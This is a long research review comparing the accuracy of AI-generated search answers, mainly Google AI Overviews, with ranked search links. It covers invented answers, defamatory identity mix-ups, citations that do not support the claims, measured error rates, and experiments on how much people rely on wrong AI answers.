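AI search tools sometimes answer questions that no page covers. In early 2024, Memon and West asked two of them, Perplexity and Arc Search, about "Jevin's theory of social echoes", which does not exist. Both described the theory confidently and cited sources that did not support the description. A conventional search engine would normally report that it had found no match. Memon and West argue that a language model without safeguards is more likely to produce a guess than a response such as "I don't know", because it works by generating plausible next words.

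Developers can reduce this tendency. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos* that Google now often shows an AI Overview even when its search finds no matching pages. The overview may suggest that the query was a typo or random typing, which is much better than inventing a theory.

### Joining facts about different parties

Some of the most damaging errors combine true statements about different people or companies. One early AI Overview credited Andrew Johnson, the American president who died in 1875, with university degrees earned between 1947 and 2012. The degrees presumably belonged to other people with the same name.

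The same kind of mistake can be much more serious for a living person. In December 2025, an AI Overview falsely stated that the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac had convictions for sexual assault, internet luring and other offences, according to The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025). It also wrongly said he was on the national sex offender registry. A First Nation near Halifax cancelled his concert because of the claims and later apologised. MacIsaac has since sued Google, according to the OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026).

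According to The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025), the AI Overview combined MacIsaac's biography with that of another man with the same surname, who appears to live in Newfoundland and Labrador. Someone who opened the articles about the other man would probably have been able to tell him apart from the well-known musician.

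A generated answer can also confuse parties that don't share a name. In September 2024, employees of Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar panel installer, found that a Google search for the company's name and "lawsuit" produced an answer falsely stating that the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. No government body had ever sued it, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025), which carries a New York Times report on the case.

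Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), which opened the company's lawsuit against Google, describes the four pages that the answer cited. One was a newspaper article about homeowners with hidden fees on their solar panels, and another was a customer review. The other two, an announcement by the attorney general and a news report, were about a real lawsuit from April 2022 against other solar companies and did not mention Wolf River.

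Other searches produced different versions of the falsehood. In one, the attorney general had sued Wolf River in 2022 "along with other solar companies". In another, the company was one of several solar lenders facing a lawsuit, although it doesn't lend money. This is a plaintiff's account, but it quotes the answers and shows how the error could have arisen. There was a lawsuit, some solar customers in Minnesota complained about hidden fees, and Wolf River sold solar panels there. The answers falsely connected these facts, which none of the cited pages did.

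The pattern is not confined to North America. In a Munich case that Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, describes, AI Overviews mixed information about two publishers with information about companies that really were disreputable. The court found that the feature had produced assertions that appeared nowhere in the cited pages, according to Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*

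### Citing a page that does not support the sentence

In the Wolf River case, the links led to pages on roughly the right subject that didn't contain the claim. Xu and colleagues looked for mismatches like this by splitting the AI Overviews they had collected into 98,020 claims and using a language model to compare each one with the text of the cited pages. Three of their examples show how a claim can fail to match the pages it cites.

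| Claim in the AI Overview | What the cited pages contained | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets for the Coachella 2026 festival are available on AXS | Other places to buy tickets, with no mention of AXS | No cited page supports it |
| Artemis II is a crewed mission that orbits the Moon | A plan to loop around the Moon without going into orbit | A cited page contradicts it |
| *Good Grief* is Dan Levy's 2024 debut as a feature director | One page dates the film to 2023 and another to 2024 | The cited pages disagree |

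Claims that no cited page mentioned were about 2.6 times as common as claims that a cited page contradicted. Some of the missing support may have been on social media pages, which the researchers did not check. An unsupported claim may also be true, since AXS might sell the tickets. Contradicted claims are more troubling. The evidence against them is on a page the summary links to, but as Xu and colleagues point out, a person who reads only the summary cannot detect the conflict.

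A test like this cannot detect errors inherited from a source. The advice about eating rocks would have passed, because the page behind it recommended eating rocks. The credibility of the sources had almost no relation to whether the claims matched them. The correlation was about 0.045, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Choosing better pages should reduce inherited errors, but it would probably do little about the errors a model makes while writing.

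### What disappears when pages are merged

The AI Overviews in that study cited a median of eight pages each. A model that condenses eight pages into a few paragraphs can leave out much of what a reader would use to weigh the pages against one another, even if every sentence it writes is accurate.

A generated answer may still name the publisher in a link, but its wording no longer shows whether the source was a hospital, a shop or an angry customer. The answer also omits signs of the source's genre, which is how a joke about glue became a cooking tip and a question in a book's title became a statement about a president.

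Generated answers can also easily present old information as current. One AI Overview stated that the 2026 Oscars would end at around 10:30 p.m., but the source that mentioned this time was describing the 2025 ceremony. Xu and colleagues still counted the claim as loosely supported because another source gave the ceremony's usual length. In an example from MIT Technology Review, a system that retrieves both the old and new versions of a policy handbook may combine them into misleading instructions.

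A generated answer can also leave out disagreement between sources. For *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025, collecting results for 243 countries. In every subject they examined, AI answers had less varied text than ranked results. To make sure they weren't just measuring the model's uniform writing style, they had another model paraphrase a quarter of both sets, and the difference remained.

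Less variety matters little when ten pages would repeat the same correct advice, but it becomes a problem when reputable sources disagree, as they might about whether to spray a weedy lawn. An answer that takes one side may contain no false statement, but the reader doesn't learn that there was a choice. Aral and colleagues recommend that search companies label contested claims instead of leaving the disagreement out of the summary.

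### Conspiracy theories in AI Overviews

A summary can also make the opposite mistake and present a dispute where the evidence is one-sided. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, September 2026) reports examples from a comparison of AI Overviews with ranked results on two conspiracy theories. One is "chemtrails", the belief that the trails behind aircraft are part of a large programme to alter the weather or climate. The other concerns "15-minute cities", an urban planning model that believers regard as an elite plan to monitor and control residents.

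The researchers used online forums and Google Trends to help them write queries, some in general terms and others in the vocabulary of believers, such as "15 minute city segregation". They collected the first page of Google's results for a week in January 2026, then compared the AI Overviews, the pages the Overviews linked to, and the ranked results.

Most AI Overviews for the believers' queries rejected the theories, but often did little more than call them misinformation. The researchers think this is too cursory, because people need facts and arguments to see why a theory is wrong. On 15-minute cities, 12.5% of the AI Overviews presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. For the query "15 minute cities versus smart cities control", the answer described control as the focus of critics' backlash, "blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance".

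Kasianenko and colleagues consider such answers to be actively promoting conspiratorial beliefs, but the example they quote reports what critics fear without saying that the fear is justified. The 12.5% therefore measures false balance more than endorsement. It also isn't an estimate of what most people see, because it comes from one week and from queries that the researchers designed to test the system.

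The ranked results for believers' queries also included YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories, so users who skipped the summary could find the same ideas in a more persuasive form. Bruns (2025), in *How Google Search and AI Overviews Respond to Query Variations*, describes an earlier stage of the project, when the team found that ranked results about chemtrails were broadly reputable and depended more on the query's subject than on its stance. The AI Overviews collected then usually did not explicitly dispute the theory.

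Google may have handled the chemtrails theory better because it has been around longer. After researchers criticised Google in 2015 for giving the theory visibility, the company demoted the problematic results. A generated answer can benefit from such changes to the search ranking it draws on. The theory about 15-minute cities is newer, and a loaded query may return fewer pages that rebut it. Google told the researchers that AI Overviews, like traditional search, are meant to match web content to the words in the query. Such matching could also explain how the word "control" in a query leads to an answer about control.

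### When merging removes an error

Combining pages can also protect people. Suppose seven of the eight pages a system retrieves warn against a weedkiller, and the eighth, from its manufacturer, recommends it. An answer that follows the majority will help someone who would otherwise have clicked on the manufacturer's page. But this works only when the majority is right. The same rule would produce a wrong answer from the mostly wrong pages that misled Pogacar's students.

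An AI search system could improve its odds of answering correctly by running extra searches of its own. If someone typed "engineered famine", the phrase that led Aslett's participants into a data void, a more neutral search could find reliable pages that the user's wording had missed.

A generated answer can also correct a false premise in the user's question. A ranked list can do this only if somebody has written a page refuting the premise and that page ranks well. Most AI Overviews in the Australian study rejected the theory even though the query used a believer's words. But the featured snippet that listed four presidents as members of the Ku Klux Klan and the AI Overview about Muslim presidents both treated a false premise as true.

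## How often is each of them wrong?

Published failure rates for AI Overviews run from 9% to more than 50%, mostly because researchers have counted different kinds of failure.

### Three ways to count a failure

Some researchers count false answers. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, gives the example of a search for the year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The AI Overview stated there was no record of his induction, although it linked to the organisation's website, which lists Ma among its 165 inductees.

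Other studies count unsupported claims, meaning those that the cited pages contradict or don't contain. In an example from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), a parent asked whether to call a doctor after their child bumped their head. The AI Overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the pages it cited gave that advice.

A study can also count citations to the wrong page as errors. Suppose a search tool quotes a newspaper article accurately but links to a copy on another website. The reader has learned nothing false, but the newspaper loses the credit and the visit.

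An answer can fail in only one of these ways. The answer about Yo-Yo Ma, for example, was false even though it linked to the right website.

### How often the answer is false

At the Times's request, the AI start-up Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches in October 2025 and repeated them in February 2026. The searches came from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers that OpenAI built to test language models. Between the two rounds, Google upgraded the model behind its most complex answers from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. AI Overviews answered 85% of the questions correctly in October and 91% in February.

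As the answers became more accurate, their links became less useful for confirming them. The share of correct answers containing something that the cited pages did not fully support rose from 37% in October to 56% in February. About 54% of all the answers were both correct and fully supported in October (the share that were correct multiplied by the share of those that were fully supported). Oumi puts the February figure at 39%.

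Oumi used language models to judge the AI Overviews. Its software took a screenshot of each overview, converted it to text and downloaded the cited pages. An OpenAI model then compared the overview's answer with the known correct answer, while Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, checked each sentence against the sources. Oumi refers to the OpenAI model as GPT-5 in one place and GPT-4 in another. Staff checked a small sample of the verdicts by hand. In 25 accurate overviews, they found no false positives from HallOumi++ and about 3% false negatives.

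The 9% error rate counts only wrong answers to the question asked. An overview that gave the right year for a museum's opening but a false detail about its founder would count as correct.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching". It prefers a version that its own staff checked, which has about a quarter as many questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points. For a score of 91%, three points is a third of the 9% error rate.

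The objection that the test questions differ from real searches is harder to answer. Most people don't search for obscure facts chosen to be difficult. Their questions may be easier than the test's or, if they concern something like a medical treatment, harder. The widely quoted estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour assumes that the test's error rate applies to all of Google's searches.

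Google's own tests suggest that retrieving pages helps. According to The Star, Google found that Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time, and the company said AI Overviews are more accurate than the model alone.

Agnoli and colleagues used questions that are harder to mark. In September 2026, they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which doctors listed what a good reply to each health question should include and avoid. An AI Overview appeared for 96% of them. GPT-4.1 marked the overviews against the doctors' lists. On a sample of 3,000 examples, it had agreed with doctors slightly more closely than the doctors agreed with one another.

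The overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy. Missing content accounted for 89% of the lost points, so the score doesn't mean that nearly half of the overviews' content was false. On questions where the doctors' list included a general check for factual errors, 93% of the overviews passed it.

For 2,065 questions, however, the doctors had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Of the overviews for these questions, 22% made at least one such claim, as did 28% of those that had passed the general check. The general check therefore missed many errors. The 22% comes only from questions where doctors expected a particular mistake, and neither figure is an error rate for ordinary health searches, which are usually much shorter than these questions (median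 length 31 words).

The overviews did better in emergencies. Of 413 questions that called for urgent care, they recommended it with suitable urgency 95% of the time.

### How often the links fail to support the text

Xu and colleagues reported that 11.0% of the 98,020 claims they took from AI Overviews on trending searches were unsupported, a much lower rate than the 33% Oumi reported for February. A cited page contradicted 2.7% of all claims, the cited pages conflicted with one another on 1.4%, and 7.0% did not appear in the text the researchers retrieved.

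Part of the difference probably comes from how much of each page the two teams checked claims against. Google's links often point to a particular passage, and Oumi gave its checker that passage with the page's title and address. Xu and colleagues also supplied the full text of the page. A claim supported only two paragraphs below the linked passage would have failed Oumi's test and passed theirs.

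Even 11.0% may be too high. If the social media and video pages that the researchers left out supported every doubtful claim in the overviews citing them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Live data also led to some claims being wrongly marked as unsupported. Only 48% of claims in the climate category matched their sources, mainly because weather pages had changed by the time the researchers downloaded them.

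The study may also have missed failures for other reasons. The software that split the overviews into claims missed about one fact in six. About half of the queries were about sports, and the sample contained only 74 AI Overviews on health.

A low rate per claim can still affect most answers, because an overview contained about 13 claims on average. At least one claim was unsupported in 58% of the overviews. If unsupported claims were scattered at random, the share would have been nearer 78%, so they tend to cluster in the same overviews. In 2.7% of the overviews, fewer than half the claims were supported.

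The health questions produced the worst results. Agnoli and colleagues used a public version of Oumi's checker, which found support for 47% of the statements it could test. The checker was stricter than the people who reviewed its results, so Agnoli and colleagues raised the estimate to 57%, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. A further 21% of all statements in the overviews were factual claims with no citation, and 9% of the overviews cited nothing. Overviews without citations were more common for long, complex and high-risk questions.

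By contrast, 95% of health claims in Xu's data had support. A strict checker can't explain all of that gap, since people who read 100 of the statements in Agnoli's study found support for only 67. The difference in questions probably explains more of it. Trending health searches are short, while HealthBench questions often describe a patient's situation in detail, so a published page is less likely to address the exact case.

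However, Agnoli and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well the links supported an overview and how well it scored for accuracy and completeness (0.01, where 0 means no relationship). Overviews with no citations scored about as well as those with them, so a reader could not have used the presence of citations to pick out the better answers to these questions. One possible explanation, which the study can't confirm, is that the model writes largely from what it learned in training and finds links that fit afterwards.

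### Do AI Overviews cite better or worse sites?

On this question, Aral and colleagues and Xu and colleagues reached opposite conclusions, but their studies differ in almost every respect.

| | Aral and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Older collections of real searches, two-thirds of them questions | Trending US searches, about half on sports |
| Dates | October 2024 to November 2025 | March and April 2026 |
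| Credibility score | Ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, in two groups: high, and medium or low | A scale from 0 to 1 that combines several expert and public ratings |
| Cited links or sites with a score | 19% | 60% |
| Result | AI Overviews cited fewer high-credibility sites | Average of 0.73 for AI Overviews and 0.65 for first-page links |

Aral and colleagues had scores for only about a fifth of the sites, and they merged the medium and low grades, so a site that is sometimes careless counted the same as one that promotes conspiracy theories. The scale in the later study covers more links and makes finer distinctions. On it, Reuters scores 1.00, the New York Times 0.86 and Facebook 0.41. But it too rates news sites, and it has no score for many other sites, such as the National Football League's.

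The choice of search results for comparison may matter more than the choice of score. Xu and colleagues collected 308,407 links from 7,583 results pages, or about 41 per page, so their "first page" must include far more than the usual ten or so ranked results. Many of these links are to social media, forums and videos, which lower the average score against which AI Overviews were compared. Aral and colleagues used the results that Google shows with a text snippet.

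Two other studies that compared AI Overviews with only the main results also found the overviews slightly worse. For searches about American politicians in December 2025, *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* reports that 11.4% of the rated sources in AI Overviews had medium or low credibility, compared with 10.6% in ranked results. Agnoli and colleagues found that health pages cited in the overviews scored lower than the top five results on four of six measures, such as whether a page named a qualified author or came from a government or academic institution. All the differences were small. The overviews relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on academic and government sources such as the Cleveland Clinic and Britain's National Health Service.

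Most likely, AI Overviews draw on better sites than the average link on a crowded results page, but on slightly weaker ones than the main results. This is an inference, because nobody has made both comparisons on the same queries. Google may also have improved its choice of sources between 2025 and 2026, but the health results from September 2026 suggest that this is not the whole explanation.

### An early test that favoured ordinary search

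In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the source. The tools gave wrong sources about 60% of the time, and Grok did so 94% of the time, as Aral and colleagues recount.

The researchers picked excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article among its first three results. This was a sensible way to test attribution, because every article could be found, but it also meant that ordinary search could not fail. Search indexes are best at matching exact strings of words, while a language model may write a plausible headline or link without having found the article.

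The Tow Center's 60% figure is the rate at which AI search tools gave wrong citations, on a task that ranked search results were certain to pass. The tools have since changed. People still sometimes quote the figure as the share of AI search answers that are false, but the Tow Center did not measure that.

### The same questions put to both

An error rate of 9% is hard to interpret unless we know how often the top search results would have been wrong about the same questions. Sometimes the results are better. The Star describes a Toronto man who asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The AI Overview replied that there were no credible reports of his death, directly above a newspaper headline about it. But Oumi didn't check whether the ranked results were accurate, and neither did Xu and colleagues or Agnoli and colleagues, so we can't tell from their studies how often this happens,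 or how often the overview is right and the top result is wrong.

*Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada, 2024) used 150 yes-or-no health questions to test four search engines (Google, Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo) and seven language models working without search. The search engines answered 50% to 70% correctly and the models about 80%.

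The search engines lost most of their points because many results did not answer the question. Of the results that did, 80% to 90% were right. A simulated user who skipped unhelpful results and accepted the first clear answer still did worse than the language models. A more careful simulated user, who read until three results had given an answer and followed the majority, looked at about five results instead of two but made no fewer wrong decisions.

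GPT-4's accuracy fell to 68% on one set of 50 questions, even with the instructions that generally worked best. Some models' scores changed considerably when the researchers reworded the instructions. Supplying search results raised the accuracy of the smaller models by up to 30%. This setup is closer to how an AI Overview works, but the models tested are now several generations old.

Small studies of single medical specialties have had conflicting results. In *Comparing large language models and search engine responses to common orthodontic questions* (Ren and Sun, 2026), experts rated replies to 45 questions about straightening teeth, giving language models a median quality score of 4.0 and search engines 3.5. A study of information about the skin condition rosacea found search engines more reliable than chatbots.

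Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) come closest to providing the missing baseline in *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers*. They took 12,165 yes-or-no questions from search logs, more than half of them about health. Between January and March 2026, they entered these into Baidu, Bing's Chinese version and Sogou, and recorded both the ranked results and the generated answers. For the ranked results, they assumed that the user would accept the first one with a clear yes or no. The "wrong" column below is 100% minus the other two columns.

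| | Right | Wrong | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, ranked results | 71.8% | 23.7% | 4.5% |
| Baidu, generated answer | 58.4% | 20.7% | 20.9% |
| Bing, ranked results | 68.7% | 23.5% | 7.8% |
| Bing, generated answer | 61.3% | 21.2% | 17.5% |
| Sogou, ranked results | 61.6% | 21.6% | 16.8% |
| Sogou, generated answer | 56.3% | 19.6% | 24.1% |

When they gave a clear answer, search results and generated answers were each right about 74% or 75% of the time. Generated answers more often gave no clear answer, so overall they were wrong slightly less often and also right less often. The error rate *e* in the formula for expected harm would therefore be nearly the same for both.

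These accuracy figures are only slightly better than what someone would get by answering "yes" to every question, since "yes" was correct for 69% of them. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the marking. A language model derived the correct answers from web pages, and other models sorted the search engines' output into yes, no or uncertain. People who checked samples of that sorting agreed with 86% of the labels for generated answers and 80% of those for ranked results. The table's row for Sogou leaves out 3,711 questions for which it had no generated answer.

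The two formats differed more when the correct answer was "no". Users who accepted the first clear search result would have been right only 32% to 45% of the time, compared with more than 88% when the answer was "yes". Following the majority of three results barely helped. Liu and colleagues suggest that web pages more readily support a claim than contradict it, which fits Pogacar and colleagues' trouble finding pages that call a treatment useless. The generated answers also leaned towards "yes", but less strongly. More than 40% of their definite answers to "no" questions were wrong, an error rate closer to that of language models working alone than to that of the search engines. They were still probably the safer choice for a "no" question such as whether cinnamon helps diabetes.

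## Does a wrong generated answer mislead more people than a page of links does?

Liu and colleagues found that ranked results and generated answers to the same questions were wrong about equally often. If that holds more widely, much depends on how many readers believe an error once it appears, which is *b* in the formula for expected harm. Two experiments gave some people a wrong generated answer and others a page of links, and in both, the people given the generated answer did much worse. But the links were ordinary ones, and most were usable, so neither experiment can show that a falsehood convinces more people in a generated answer than in a list of links.

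### Choosing a car with a wrong figure

In the car-buying experiment that Spatharioti and colleagues ran in spring 2023, each participant chose one SUV from each of five pairs, using either a page of links or the GPT-3.5 tool, which gave no sources. The first four pairs were easy for the tool, and the fifth included the Toyota 4Runner.

On the easy pairs, people with the tool chose correctly 95.3% of the time and people with links 92.3%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The tool roughly halved the time per choice, from 3.4 minutes to 1.6. On the fifth pair, 47% of people with the tool chose correctly, compared with 93% of people with links.

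On the fifth pair, 27 of the 51 people who used the tool ended up with a wrong answer from it, and all 27 chose the wrong car. The other 24 got a right answer, and all of them chose the right car.

The two groups differed in how they searched. Of the 27, 23 searched only once, and most of those pasted in the whole question. People who put the question in their own words tended to get the right figures, as did all 11 who split it into four or more searches. These people never saw the error. Nobody who received a wrong answer went back to check a figure.

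At the end, both groups rated their results about equally reliable, mostly at 4 or 5 out of 5. People with the tool enjoyed the experience more, at 4.41 compared with 3.10.

A current AI Overview works from retrieved pages and links to them, so the result for a 2023 model answering from memory may not apply to it. The researchers also chose the 4Runner because the model failed on it. The experiment recruited 90 people, but the published statistics imply that the final analysis included only 29 people who used links, 27 of whom chose correctly. If the ten people missing from the analysis had given up on the slower task of using links, those who stayed may have been unusually patient. That can't explain the whole gap, because even if all ten had used links and chosen the wrong car, 69% of the links group would have been right.

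### A wrong AI Overview above real links

A more recent experiment is closer to what people see on Google. In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) gave 261 people one medical question each and a search engine on which they could type any query and open any page. For 88 people, the engine returned ten links. Another 81 got ten links with an AI Overview above them. The remaining 92 had the links, the overview and a chatbot that coached them in judging sources but would not answer the medical question.

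Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the overviews from the search result snippets, but the researchers had it give the wrong answer whenever someone tried to get a direct answer to the medical question.

Of the 88 people who had only links, 58 (65.9%) answered correctly, compared with 35 of the 81 (43.2%) who had the wrong overview. The difference is 23 points, but with groups of this size the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 37 points. The questions had only two possible answers, so people with the wrong overview did slightly worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. The chatbot group scored between the other two, at 52.2%.

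People were about equally confident with links (5.33 on a seven-point scale) and with the overview (5.27). The overview reduced the share of people who opened any result from 85.2% to 64.2%, and only 42.4% of those with the chatbot opened one. Across the experiment, people who opened at least one result were right 62% of the time, compared with 40% for those who opened none. Part of that gap arises because the group with no wrong overview also opened results most often, so the gap overstates how much reading the pages protects people.

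If the overview only turned right answers into wrong ones, it misled about a third of the people who would have been right with links alone. That is a large share, but far below the 27 out of 27 in the car experiment. The car buyers had nothing else on the screen to compare with the tool's figure, while these people had ten search results below the overview.

The overview also seems to have done more damage on some questions than on others. The table shows the share of correct answers, calculated from the paper's regression. The regression assumes that the overview changed the odds of a right answer by the same factor for all three questions, so these are smoothed estimates rather than counts.

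| Question | True answer | Links only | Links and wrong overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does melatonin help with jet lag? | Yes | 95% | 83% |
| Do antioxidants help women who have trouble conceiving? | No | 57% | 26% |
| Does traction (stretching the spine) help low back pain? | No | 47% | 19% |

The raw figures for melatonin support the same conclusion without that assumption. Only about 9 of the 85 people who got this question answered it wrongly, although roughly two-thirds of the 85 must have been in the groups with a wrong overview, so the false "no" persuaded few people.

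The search results may help to explain this. Bink and colleagues used a model to label every snippet. In the links group, 40.1% of snippets contained only the answer "yes", 19.3% contained only "no", and the rest contained both or neither. First clicks were far more lopsided, with 93 on snippets containing only "yes" and 3 on snippets containing only "no".

So even the ordinary links leaned towards "yes", which was the wrong answer to two of the three questions. A wrong overview about antioxidants probably agreed with most of the links below it, while a wrong one about melatonin contradicted them. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found something similar with links alone, where a single false result among nine accurate ones got very few clicks. But the snippet counts are averages over all three questions, and many people may have believed in melatonin before they searched.

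### Neither experiment tested wrong links

In both experiments, the researchers put the error only in the generated answer. If one person reads an AI Overview recommending the wrong weedkiller and another reads ten sound gardening pages, the second person will probably make the better choice, mainly because the first had bad information. To find out whether the format made things worse, a third person would have to read ten pages recommending the wrong weedkiller.

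The two experiments are useful because they measure the damage a wrong generated answer does when the links are fine. That must happen often, since a model can misread good pages. But it isn't what people usually mean when they call generated answers more misleading than search results.

Pogacar and colleagues did test wrong links, and mostly wrong results cut their students' accuracy by 20 points, from 43% to 23%. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, 23 points, in the AI Overview experiment, but that similarity isn't enough to conclude that the two formats are about equally dangerous.

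The two drops in score are measured from different baselines. Pogacar's 43% is the score of students who saw no search results, whereas the 65.9% in the newer experiment is the score of people who saw ordinary links. Pogacar's students who saw mostly correct results scored 65%. Those who saw mostly wrong results scored 42 points lower, nearly twice the drop caused by the wrong overview.

The students in Pogacar's study, however, saw much more wrong information, with eight wrong results out of ten instead of one wrong overview above a usable list. They also had three answers to choose from instead of two, and couldn't change the query. Any of these differences could shift the result by several points, so the comparison doesn't show which format misleads more people. It does show that wrong links can mislead people on the same scale.

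In the experiment on featured snippets, a wrong passage in a box cut accuracy by 30 points, although no language model wrote it. Much of the effect of a wrong AI Overview may therefore come from its place at the top of the page and its direct reply to the question.

### The same passages, read directly or through ChatGPT

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, came closer to a like-for-like comparison by giving both groups information from the same ten Wikipedia passages. They asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each as true or false. The claims came from a collection that people had written to fool one another. One example is "Only one spacecraft has visited the planet and Neptune has more than 13 moons", which is true.

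One group of 16 people saw only the claims, another could read the ten passages, and a third read a short explanation that ChatGPT wrote from those passages. ChatGPT judged 78% of the claims correctly.

| | All claims | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | Time per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 minutes |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 minute |

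Overall, people scored almost the same with ChatGPT's explanations as with the passages. But those with the explanations did 8 points better when ChatGPT was right and 19 points worse when it was wrong. When it was wrong, they also did worse than people who had read nothing.

The claims that ChatGPT got wrong were harder even for people who never saw its explanations, so the explanations don't account for the whole drop from 87% to 35%. The 19-point gap is a better measure of their effect, though with 16 people in each group the true gap could be as small as 2 points or as large as 36.

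Participants commonly said they made their choices because the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or because they knew nothing about the subject and so trusted ChatGPT. They spent about as long on the claims with wrong explanations as on the others, which suggests that the errors didn't make them pause.

This experiment isolates the errors that a model adds while writing. For 81.5% of the claims, the passages contained every sentence needed to reach the right verdict. The experiment cannot show what happens when the pages themselves are false. In that case, people who read the pages directly lose the advantage that the passages gave readers here.

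Si and colleagues also tested two remedies. One group saw the explanation together with the passages, and another saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim. Both remedies reduced reliance on wrong explanations, but neither made people more accurate overall than the passages alone. Of the five conditions, the explanation with passages most resembles a results page with an AI Overview, except that the passages were already open on the screen.

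Having the text within easy reach seems to matter. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people reviewed an AI system's verdicts on claims from fact-checking websites. They could reveal two evidence documents by clicking on a box in the same window. People overwhelmingly picked the evidence as the most useful thing on the screen, whether the verdict was right or wrong. They used it less when the system also gave a written explanation.

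### Wrong answers about videos

A written source takes a minute or two to check, but a video can take much longer. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) asked 917 people in the United States and Britain about the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. Each round had three questions, and the answers were in three YouTube videos. The videos ran for less than a minute in some groups and for one to five minutes in others.

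Some people had only the videos, while others also had an assistant, based on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, that could process the videos and answer questions about them. For one group, the assistant was helpful in the first two rounds, but in the third the researchers had it give plausible wrong answers. More than 90% of its replies in that round were wrong.

In that round, people who had not watched the relevant part of the video got only about 20% of their answers right, compared with about half for people who had also skipped it but had no assistant. The wrong assistant lowered accuracy much less among people who had watched, by 9 percentage points for short videos and 5 for long ones. But 45% of the answers about short videos and 60% of those about long ones came from people who hadn't watched. Average confidence stayed around 4.5 out of 5 in every group.

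People chose whether to watch, so some of the difference between watchers and non-watchers may reflect how careful they were. A minority did seem to become suspicious. On short videos, people asked the assistant and then watched the relevant segment for 15.7% of answers with the wrong assistant, compared with 7.9% with the helpful one. On long videos, the shares were 13.8% and 9.9%.

The order of the rounds probably made the errors more convincing. People saw the wrong answers after two rounds in which the assistant had been reliable, just as the car buyers got to the 4Runner after four easy pairs. This is fairly similar to real search, where most answers are right, but Møller and colleagues point out that their result reflects trust built up this way, not the effect of a deceptive assistant in general.

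This experiment has the same gap as the others. The people without an assistant had accurate videos, so the experiment can't show whether a video with a false account of the robbery would have misled as many people as the false summary did.

### One-sided summaries and opinions

On contested subjects, a summary can mislead by leaving out half the evidence. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 Americans a mock results page about raw milk, fluoride in tap water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Of the twelve results on each page, four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral.

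About a fifth of the participants saw only this list. The others also saw a summary of about 100 words, either at the top or in the middle of the page. OpenAI's GPT-4o had been instructed to mention only the benefits or only the harms, and it wrote each summary entirely from the headlines and snippets on the page, so the summaries added no new information.

The summaries still changed people's views. On a six-point scale, summaries of the benefits made attitudes 0.38 points more favourable than the list alone did, and summaries of the harms made them 0.40 points less favourable. Each shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small for one person but could matter across millions. Summaries of the harms also affected what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while summaries of the benefits had no clear effect on either. Attitudes moved somewhat more when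 the summary was at the top.

Yiwei Xu and colleagues kept the facts on the page constant, so their experiment isolates the effect of adding a summary. It is less clear that the shift came from the summary being AI-generated. Anyone who read both the summary and the list met the same arguments twice, and a one-sided paragraph by a human editor might have had the same effect. Participants also couldn't click on the results, which had invented web addresses, so they had fewer ways to resist the summary's influence. Nobody saw a one-sided list, so the experiment can't compare a slanted summary with slanted links.

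*AI-Supported Information Seeking* similarly reports that slanted AI search answers strongly affected people's attitudes to ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates. A flattering tone had a smaller, separate effect. In the experiment on health topics, people who generally trusted AI tended to be more easily persuaded, but in the one on voting, prior trust in AI made people less susceptible.

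An older experiment on answer boxes did include slanted links. Epstein and colleagues slanted the whole list of results towards one Australian candidate, and showed about half of the 421 participants an answer box favouring the same candidate as well. The slanted list alone raised support for that candidate by 44.1% on the combined measure. With the box added, the rise was 48.7%, a difference that could be due to chance, but people opened fewer results, 3.35 instead of 4.25. A slanted box above a neutral list raised support by 38.6%.

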